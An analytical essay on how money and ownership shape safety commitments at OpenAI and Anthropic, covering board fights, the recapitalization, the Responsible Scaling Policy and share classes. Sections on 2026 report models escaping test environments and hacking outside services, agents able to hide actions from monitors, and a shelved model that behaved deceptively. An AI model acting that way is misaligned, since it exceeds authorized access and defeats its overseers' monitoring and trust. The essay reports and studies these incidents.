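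The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and nobody overruled them in court or found a flaw in their authority. But they couldn't run OpenAI without its staff, and after Microsoft's offer the staff no longer needed OpenAI. This fits Emerson's account of power almost exactly. The 2019 rules kept financial interests out of directors' votes, but those votes could take effect only if people with such interests cooperated.

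Many employees also had money at stake that week. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. This gave them a strong financial reason to sign the letter, but they had other reasons too. They had received little explanation for the dismissal and could see their employer collapsing, and once most colleagues had signed, refusing would have been awkward. About 95% of the workforce signed, so we can't tell from the signatures alone who acted out of greed, loyalty or alarm. It would help to know whether recent recruits with no shares to sell were slower to sign.

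It is also unclear whether the dispute was about safety. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about safety. One source in Fan and Nguyen's account says Altman and Brockman's interest in commercialization conflicted with the nonprofit mission that Sutskever and his allies favoured. The episode is therefore good evidence that formal control can fail under financial pressure, but much weaker evidence that money overrode a particular judgment about risk.

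### The closing of the safety teams

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounds, because the 20% referred to a fixed amount of computing power. If, for illustration, OpenAI had 100 units in 2023 and doubled that amount every year, it would have 1,600 units four years later, and the promised 20 units would be 1.25% of the total.

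OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned, and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported the same month that the team had never received the share of computing power it was promised. Few former employees had been as outspoken, perhaps partly because under OpenAI's exit agreements they could lose their equity if they criticized the company.

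This case fits incentive drift better than the 2019 change does. OpenAI had made a specific promise about computing power, a scarce resource that its products also needed, and it did not report finding that controlling very capable AI was easier than it had thought. But the crisis over Altman's dismissal could also explain the timing. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman, so he might well have left even if the team had received all the computing power it asked for. Leike was also a party to an internal dispute, and outsiders can't check how OpenAI divided its computing power.

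In February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which it had formed in September 2024 to explain and promote the company's mission to employees and the public. It moved the team's six or seven members to other work, made their leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", and described the change as a routine reorganization. That is plausible, since the team was small and did not do technical research as Superalignment had. Together with the earlier departure of the staff who founded Anthropic, the two closures make a selection effect likely, because people who thought safety was losing priority had repeated reasons to leave. Neither closure shows that OpenAI stopped working on safety.

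### The recapitalization of October 2025

The cap on profits had become an obstacle to raising larger sums. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the partnership into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance its shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that opposed the plan, says in its *November update* that it would have left the nonprofit with no more control than an ordinary minority shareholder.

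Nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition "advances serious misconceptions", and defended its commitment to its founding principles. It had already retreated on the main point in early May, when it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

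The recapitalization went through in October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of the company through a special class of shares. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), only the Foundation's board can decide to give up those shares. The company must have the same mission as the Foundation and must keep publishing the Charter. Stokel-Walker adds that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

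After the change, the Foundation held about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays figures from a tax filing that the New York Times obtained. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held equity worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion. It had started that year with about $14 million on hand.

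Whether this was a good exchange for the charity depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Let $C$ be the most that all capped investors and employees could have received, and $V$ the total value the company eventually pays out. Under the old rules the nonprofit would have received $V - C$ if $V$ exceeded $C$, and otherwise nothing. An uncapped 26% stake gives it $0.26V$. The two are equal when

$$V - C = 0.26V, \quad \text{so} \quad V = \frac{C}{0.74} \approx 1.35C$$

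The Foundation's new stake is worth more than its old claim below that value and less above it. This comparison ignores later share issues, the extra share rights and the order of payments. In 2019 OpenAI expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. If $V$ were 100 times $C$, the nonprofit would have received 99% of the total under the old rules and would receive 26% now. The Foundation gained security if OpenAI is moderately successful, but gave up most of the money it would have received from the very large success that the cap was meant for.

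The recapitalization also changed the Foundation's incentives. Nearly all its wealth is now in the company it is supposed to restrain, and that wealth is meant to pay for disease research and for reducing the harms of AI. Even a director who owns no shares could therefore believe that a higher valuation will save lives. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement is stronger than the earlier proposals but says of the directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has taken some steps to address this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

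The attorneys general are the main reason the nonprofit kept control. They made the mission take priority in decisions on safety and security, though Not For Private Gain regrets that this priority doesn't clearly cover lobbying. Commercial pressure has kept growing. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI confidentially filed papers for a stock-market listing in June 2026 but had not decided on a date. That spring, OpenAI had also issued new principles, which replace many of the Charter's commitments with suggestions for the whole industry, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The Charter remains online alongside these vaguer principles.

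### Musk v. OpenAI and the founders' motives

Musk sued OpenAI, arguing that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity he had funded into a business without his knowledge. The trial ended on 18 May 2026. A nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for it.

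The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, explains that under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found that the claims were filed too late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. Musk asked for a separate judgment that he could appeal immediately. The case has since moved on to competition law, and a mediator is trying to settle the whole case.

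The documents from the case are better evidence of motives than the verdict is. In private notes from autumn 2017, Brockman asked himself what would get him to a billion dollars. He also wrote that it would be a lie to claim commitment to the nonprofit if the founders turned it into a company three months later. OpenAI objected that Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes selectively and that the notes concerned negotiations over Musk's own demands. Emails that OpenAI published show that Musk sought majority ownership and control of a for-profit OpenAI that year.

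Brockman's notes show that by 2017 at least one founder was thinking about personal wealth alongside the mission. They are weak evidence that the founding promise in 2015 was deceptive, because he wrote them almost two years later. They also don't establish what Altman or Sutskever wanted.

### Warnings made before 2020

Musk gave the earliest warning. In November 2015, before OpenAI launched, he wrote to Brockman that paying people a nonprofit salary plus stock in Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then ran, would muddy their incentives. He suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. The arrangement he criticized was different from the later one, but he was right that the form of pay could matter as much as the employer's legal form.

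In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman raised another danger when they told Musk that the proposed company would give him a path to absolute control over AGI, even though he said he didn't want such control. Their warning was about one person's power and didn't cover a staff revolt or dependence on Microsoft.

OpenAI itself made the most accurate predictions, in its founding announcement, the Charter's clause on conflicts of interest, and the 2019 rule for directors who held stakes. All these authors had an interest in the structures they discussed, and Musk had a large one, but they all wrote well before the events of 2023. They offered no remedy for the possibility that employees with shares and another job offer could defeat a board that held no shares.

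### The paused training and the shelved release of 2026

Several decisions in 2026 went against OpenAI's commercial interests. In July its models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, though smaller-scale training continued.

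OpenAI's two reasons were the attack and preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own rules. OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The safeguards remained a burden even after training resumed, because the new monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work uses.

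In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, posted on 23 October, describes moving training into offline environments and using the company's own models to attack the barriers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, dates the restart to 1 October. Meanwhile, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

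On 28 September OpenAI also confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). The company had planned to launch the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and telling users what it had done. It also behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor, according to Rai (2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

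These decisions are evidence against any claim that OpenAI always puts revenue first. The incidents best explain the timing of the two pauses, since each pause directly followed an incident, and test results explain the shelved release. Outside pressure probably also contributed. Rai describes growing scrutiny of AI companies, and that month Altman had joined calls for slower development.

There is less evidence that the nonprofit structure made the difference. OpenAI's August post mentioned neither the Foundation nor its board, and a company manager explained the September decision. Stokel-Walker notes that under the company's rules, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The safety committee may have pressed for caution in private, but the public explanations make sense without assuming that it did.

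Because it depends on revenue, OpenAI also had commercial reasons to act as it did. Hacking other firms invites lawsuits and regulation, and customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work. These reasons are much weaker for the kind of danger the Superalignment team was set up to study, one that is remote, that experts disagree about and that no customer would notice.

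## Anthropic's pause commitment and its ownership structure

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021 because they feared OpenAI would not develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). In 2023 they gave Anthropic two protections against commercial pressure: a published promise to stop work if safeguards fell behind, and a trust whose members own no shares and would eventually choose most of the board. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. The trust remains, but since Anthropic went public in November, it has shared formal power with the founders, whose combined stake is worth well over $100 billion.

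### When Anthropic had to stop

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's published set of rules for which safeguards a model needs, given its capabilities. Its early versions sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, belonged at ASL-3 and needed strong protection against theft and misuse. The table shows when each version required the company to stop.

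| Version | When Anthropic had to stop | Exceptions and changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its ability to build bigger models outran its ability to meet the safety rules for them | Possible loosening in an extreme emergency, such as reckless scaling by a rogue state |
| 2.0, October 2024 | When a model in training matched one that needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place | Possible lowering of safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent ones |
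| 2.1, March 2025 | As in 2.0 | New danger thresholds for weapons and for AI research |
| 2.2, May 2025 | As in 2.0 | Narrower security standard at ASL-3 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No fixed point while rivals keep going | Possible delay if Anthropic has a clear lead and the risk is serious |

The first version came closest to an unconditional promise. Its exception was for a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, and few readers would have applied it to an ordinary competitor. A year later, Anthropic wrote in a footnote to version 2.0 that it might relax its safeguards if another developer was already creating the danger, because its own contribution would then be small. It said it would in that case publicly admit the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

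Version 2.2 kept the rule on stopping but changed what triggered it. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the required security so that it no longer had to protect against some sophisticated insiders. About a week later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3. Outsiders can't tell whether the company would have failed the older standard. But its promise to stop is only as strict as that standard, which Anthropic could change shortly before having to meet it.

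In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced the automatic stop with Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its safety plans, and Risk Reports, which assess how dangerous its models are. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and put most of the stricter demands in the second list. Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

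### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to study the most advanced models and to influence how others handle them. In 2023, Anthropic had also hoped that rivals would copy its policy and governments would turn it into law. Several rivals did publish similar frameworks, but the political climate in Washington moved against regulation. Some of the safeguards planned for the most dangerous models, such as security against theft by a state, looked unachievable for any company working alone.

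Holden Karnofsky, who sat on OpenAI's board in 2019 and now works at Anthropic, defended the new version in a post. His more interesting argument is that if a finding of high risk automatically halts the business, everyone who contributes to that finding is under pressure to conclude that the risk is low or that a safeguard is good enough. He says people can write more frankly when their report has no automatic consequence. Karnofsky has an interest in the matter, since he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. But his argument is close to the one Moore and colleagues make about auditors, and the ASL-3 change of May 2025 could be an example of the pressure he describes.

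Removing the pause rule reduces the pressure for a reassuring report but doesn't eliminate it, because staff who own shares still gain from one even when no pause depends on it. The change also lets managers carry on after reading a frank finding that would have forced them to act under the old policy.

Critics of the change point out that Anthropic could have made the same argument about rivals in September 2023, when nobody expected every other developer to stop if Anthropic did. A promise that lasts only until it becomes expensive gives outsiders little to rely on. Anthropic had also described a different role for itself in March 2023, when it wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that its job would be to collect the evidence and sound the alarm if AI turned out to be very hard to make safe. A leading company would give a stronger warning by halting its own training than by publishing a report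 and training the next model.

The two sides mainly disagree about what others would do if Anthropic paused. If nothing changed elsewhere, the frontier would lose one relatively careful developer. If the pause prompted governments to act or embarrassed rivals into slowing down, it could do more good than anything else the company does. There is little evidence either way, because no leading developer has stopped for long while its rivals continued.

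### Money, rivals and the Pentagon in February 2026

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Twelve days earlier, Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round that valued it at $380 billion, and by May its valuation had reached $965 billion, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. The timing proves little, because Anthropic raised money so often that almost any date would have fallen near a round. The first version came out six days before Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion, so Anthropic could evidently attract capital with the promise in place.

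The dispute with the Pentagon peaked in the same week. The government wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Before the end of the month, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. It seems unlikely that the new policy was a concession to the government, although some readers took it for one. The dispute was about how customers may use finished models, while the policy governs when Anthropic may build them. If Anthropic had been trying to placate the Pentagon, it would have relaxed the limits on use that the Pentagon objected to.

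The four tests for drift give a mixed result for version 3.0. Anthropic loosened a commitment, and the change favoured its investors and its sales. But the company does not seem to consider AI less dangerous than before. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, and the company repeated its warnings of catastrophe to investors eight months later. This fits a deliberate compromise better than moral seduction, in which the leaders would have come to believe the risk was smaller.

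Anthropic did give new evidence, but it concerned politics and competition. Washington's hostility to regulation was a real change after 2023. It also counts in Anthropic's favour that the company had said in a 2024 footnote that a reckless rival might lead it to change its mind. But Version 3.0 of the policy goes further than the footnote, which let Anthropic relax its safeguards only if a rival passed a particular threshold without any. Under the new policy, the existence of close competitors is enough to remove the obligation to stop.

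Comparison with other organizations helps little. OpenAI had added a similar clause about rivals to its safety framework in April 2025, but it also has investors and customers. Every frontier developer faces those pressures, so nobody can observe what a comparable laboratory without them would have done.

Anthropic has since kept to the same position. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but thinks any slowdown in development should be industry-wide. In November, Anthropic released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the day before it published the price range for its shares. Rzeczpospolita notes that these were its first frontier models since Amodei's appeal, and that Anthropic said they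 had passed rigorous safety tests. None of this breaks a promise, but Anthropic now slows down only under a condition it can't bring about alone, so its position offers very little resistance to commercial pressure.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

From its first version, the policy required the board to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the trust is the main formal check on how the company handles its commitments. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements that insulate them from any financial interest in the company.

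Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's company now is. Shareholders in an ordinary company of this kind still elect the directors and can replace them, so Anthropic's design adds a trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes how the outside lawyers who designed the trust created a special class of shares, Class T, that lets the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. A director who puts safety before profit then need not fear dismissal by investors.

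The trust was slow to use this power. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, answers "Kinda" to the question of whether it elects a majority of the board as promised. Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had joined the board, giving the trust's appointees a majority. That was seven weeks after version 3.0 took effect, so they did not have a majority when the board approved the end of the pause commitment, though they might well have voted for it anyway. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026), an automated comparison of claims with the company's charter, dates the end of the phase-in to November 2024. If that is right, the trust could have had its majority more than a year earlier.

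Four of the trust's five seats were filled in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees who can't easily judge a technical claim about risk have to rely on the people who make it, and most of the experts available to them work for Anthropic.

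### Early doubts about the trust

An early warning came from Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked AI companies' safety practices. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), he wrote that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust and that Anthropic had published none of the details. He added that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

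He was referring to what Anthropic called a failsafe, which let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats. Anthropic defended the failsafe as caution about an untested design, since a badly designed trust with permanent power could also do harm. Without knowing the thresholds, outsiders could not tell how easily stockholders could use the failsafe. One fear was that Amazon and Google together might hold enough shares to do so.

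Stein-Perlman later obtained the charter and discussed it in *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*. He read one clause as letting the Class T shares exist forever unless the trust itself decided otherwise, a reading he said "seems crazy", and he could not resolve a tension between two of the articles. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the same charter, from a year after the phase-in, changing the trust required either 75% of the voting common stock held by founders or 85% of all voting power.

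Investors would have struggled to assemble 85% against the founders' wishes, so the trust was not powerless in the way Stein-Perlman had feared. But the other route gave much of the decision to the founders, who are the executives the trust is meant to check. Investors' power remained a concern until the listing. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a Harvard Law paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but also noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust.

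### Five classes of shares

Anthropic changed its share structure before going public. In August 2026, The Information reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that the company's leaders would get extra voting power for the first time. In September, it reported that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve the plan. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for investors it filed on 26 October, lists five classes of common stock.

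| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders, including the founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes, as for Class A |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
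| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Amazon and Google hold non-voting Class N shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). This largely removes the earlier concern that they could vote to abolish the trust, at least while they keep those shares. Class N shares generally convert to voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

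The founders' single share has no fixed number of votes. If ordinary shareholders have $A$ votes, the founders' share gets the number $F$ that makes it 50.1% of the total:

$$\frac{F}{F + A} = 0.501, \quad \text{so} \quad F = \frac{0.501}{0.499}A \approx 1.004A$$

When Anthropic issues more shares to the public, $A$ grows and $F$ grows with it, so selling stock can't dilute the founders' control. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the founders' share of the votes, so four of them can settle most general questions. If they can't reach a majority, their share generally divides the same way the public's votes do.

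The trust picks the majority of the board, and the founders can decide who fills the other seats. Class F shares don't vote on the directors whom the trust selects. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) rightly warns against adding the two powers together as if they were percentages of one vote.

The founders' share also separates control from wealth. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and keep the same say. In principle this reduces equity dependence, because a founder who has given away most of their shares can more easily vote for a costly delay. But the founders could also lose almost all financial interest in the company, or change their minds about its purpose, and still control it.

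The arrangement ends once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, also reports a 450-day transition before the share disappears. According to Reuters' report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. The trust will be the strongest body in the company if it still holds its Class T share at that point.

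### Overruling the trust

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust exercises its authority through the board. If the trustees thought Amodei was neglecting safety, they would have to elect directors who agreed, and those directors would have to vote him out. Under the prospectus, the trustees have no role in daily management or setting strategy, so they also depend on directors and executives to learn that something is wrong.

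The founders can't prevent such a change with their Class F share alone, but Mowshowitz finds in the prospectus that they can overrule the trust together with the employees. This appears to be a main purpose of Class E, which gives employees a vote on a short list of protected matters but no claim on profits. According to Libnanews, the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment, separate from ordinary shareholder votes. Outside investors could once have ended the trust with a large enough supermajority, but they no longer seem able to do so by themselves.

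Anthropic has thus moved the power to override the trust from its financiers towards its own people. In a filing quoted by KSL, it defends such provisions as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". There are good reasons to prefer insiders, since the founders and many employees joined because they worried about AI, and they know more about the company's models than a pension fund does. A trust that nobody could overrule would also be dangerous if the trustees became careless or someone hostile took control of it.

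But the insiders also have the most at stake. The Class E shares have no monetary value, though many of the employees who vote them also own ordinary stock. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 1.7 billion Class A shares belonging to the seven founders, including some options, or roughly 243 million each. At the offer price of $83, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave about $4 billion.

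In OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, employees with shares to sell forced directors who held none to back down. Anthropic's employees wouldn't need to threaten to leave, because they could join the founders in a lawful vote to remove the trust. The trust has some protection because both groups must agree. A founder who has lost the staff's confidence can't remove it, and neither can staff who want their shares to rise while the founders want to wait. The trust would be weakest in a dispute like OpenAI's, with the founders and most employees on one side and the trustees on the other.

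Nobody knows how such a dispute would end, because the trust has never openly opposed the founders. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* calls the question one of the murkier aspects of the structure. Other details favour the founders in small ways. The trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. Neither of the two outside members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, is an AI researcher.

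### Revenue and computing commitments

Voting rights protect the founders from shareholders who want quick profits, but not from customers and suppliers. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and its five biggest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. None accounted for more than 10%, so no single customer has the power over Anthropic that a developer has over an evaluator. But many customers can leave at any time, and they would probably leave together if a rival's models were clearly better.

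Computing power is a much tighter constraint, because Anthropic has promised to buy it years ahead. The Los Angeles Times counts roughly $500 billion in deals that Anthropic can't cancel, including $110 billion with Amazon, $114.5 billion with Google, $44.9 billion with Microsoft and $120.5 billion with a subsidiary of SpaceX. Estimates vary with what they include, and they rose as the listing approached. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives a figure of $895.4 billion from an amended filing.

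At the end of October, Anthropic's sales were running at about $81 billion a year, and its spending commitments come to eleven times that. If payments were spread evenly over ten years, the length of some of the contracts, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year, more than its current revenue. It can pay these bills only by growing, and growth depends on selling better models. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this.

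These contracts make a pause more expensive. In 2023, halting training would mainly have meant lost progress. Now Anthropic would still have to make the payments while the new chips trained nothing, although it could use some of them to serve existing customers. The contracts can therefore make the company much less able to act on the danger, even if no one who signed them has changed their mind about it.

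The suppliers are also investors or are becoming investors. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology firms bought $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the listing. These shares carry no general vote, but the suppliers also have influence that doesn't come from their shares, because they control a resource that is, in Pfeffer and Salancik's terms, both critical and hard to replace. Anthropic has reduced this dependence by buying from several rivals, but all of them would gain if it trained larger models.

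Anthropic has enough cash to survive a pause of several weeks or months. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. The roughly $105 billion that the company itself raised in November brings the total to about $237 billion, before fees and later spending. Anthropic therefore couldn't credibly claim that it had to decline such a pause to avoid bankruptcy.

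### The warnings to investors

American law encourages companies to tell investors about everything that might go wrong, and Anthropic's list of risks runs to about 94 pages. In it, Anthropic says that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern. Nolan highlights a less familiar admission, that Anthropic may become less able to measure whether its models are behaving as intended, because they now write much of its code, perform some of its safety research, and have become better at getting round safety techniques.

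Anthropic also tells investors that it may make decisions that conflict with their short-, medium- or long-term financial interests, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports. It says that it may delay or abandon opportunities and that it can't promise to achieve its purpose.

Readers disagree about how candid the prospectus is. Nolan calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest from any company about to list. Mowshowitz complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats controlling AI as a fairly ordinary problem and plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. Both can be right, since a warning can be startling for a prospectus and still milder than what the same people have said elsewhere. Risk factors are weak evidence in any case, because they protect a company from lawsuits and it can easily add one more. The statement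 that Anthropic may give up profit for safety does have some value, because an investor who later sues over a delayed model will have been warned.

### The listing

Anthropic sold about 956 million shares at $83 on 18 November, above its initial range of $70 to $78, and the founders sold another 23 million for around $1.9 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17, 17% above the sale price. Reports of a $2 trillion company, such as The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), refer to the early peak. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the value at the close at $1.3 trillion on the shares then outstanding, or $1.8 trillion including shares that staff and others have a right to receive.

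Investors bought in record amounts although they can't outvote the founders. This is evidence against an old worry that markets would refuse to fund a company governed this way. It may also mean that buyers didn't expect the mission to cost them much. In the weeks before the sale, prospective investors had cut their estimates of the company's fair value from as much as $2 trillion to around $1.2 trillion, after a briefing on its finances and a fall in technology shares, and none of the reported reasons involved the trust.

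The listing also makes the financial effect of safety decisions easier to see. Before November, the value of a founder's stake changed when Anthropic raised money or let staff sell shares, but now it changes with the share price. The first day's rise added about $3.4 billion to each founder's holding, and news of a delayed model could remove as much in an afternoon. The founders can ignore shareholders' votes, but they and their employees will see the share price every day.

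### Decisions that cost Anthropic money

Anthropic has made expensive choices since dropping the pause commitment, and the clearest is its refusal of the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. A divided appeals panel let the designation stand in September, and Anthropic is now seeking a rehearing before the full court. The company warns investors that the dispute could significantly harm its reputation however it ends, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection.

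The refusal is hard to explain by financial motives, since giving way would have kept a large customer and avoided a quarrel with the government just before a stock market listing. Refusing may have helped Anthropic recruit and keep staff who care about such limits, but nobody could have been confident that this would outweigh the loss. The refusal is good evidence that the founders will give up revenue to keep some commitments. It is weaker evidence that they would halt training, because a halt would put the whole business at risk instead of one part of its sales.

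Anthropic has also stopped some of its own work. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured tests. In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. It did this without waiting for competitors, which is slightly at odds with the claim that stopping alone achieves nothing. The explanation is probably that these pauses were narrow and followed incidents for which Anthropic could be blamed, whereas the abandoned promise would have required it to stop before any harm occurred, based on a capability test.

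In September Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever its rivals did. Evaluators who can watch training and read internal discussions could notice a weakened standard sooner than outsiders who see only the published policy. METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments, is one of the few organizations that can do this work. But Anthropic decides which evaluators to admit, so the people best placed to report that its judgment has drifted will need its permission to stay.

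## Safety staff who own shares in the company they judge

An evaluator inside Anthropic will mostly review the work of employees who own part of the company. Safety staff there and at OpenAI choose which dangers to test for and judge whether a safeguard is good enough. A finding that delays a model can reduce the value of their own shares.

### How staff earn and sell shares

AI companies pay employees partly in shares, or in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Employees earn these gradually, which is called vesting. If a company grants someone $4 million of shares over four years and they resign after two, they keep half and lose the rest. Resigning in protest is therefore expensive even when nobody threatens to punish it. Competition for staff can loosen these terms. Fortune's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025) reported one example.

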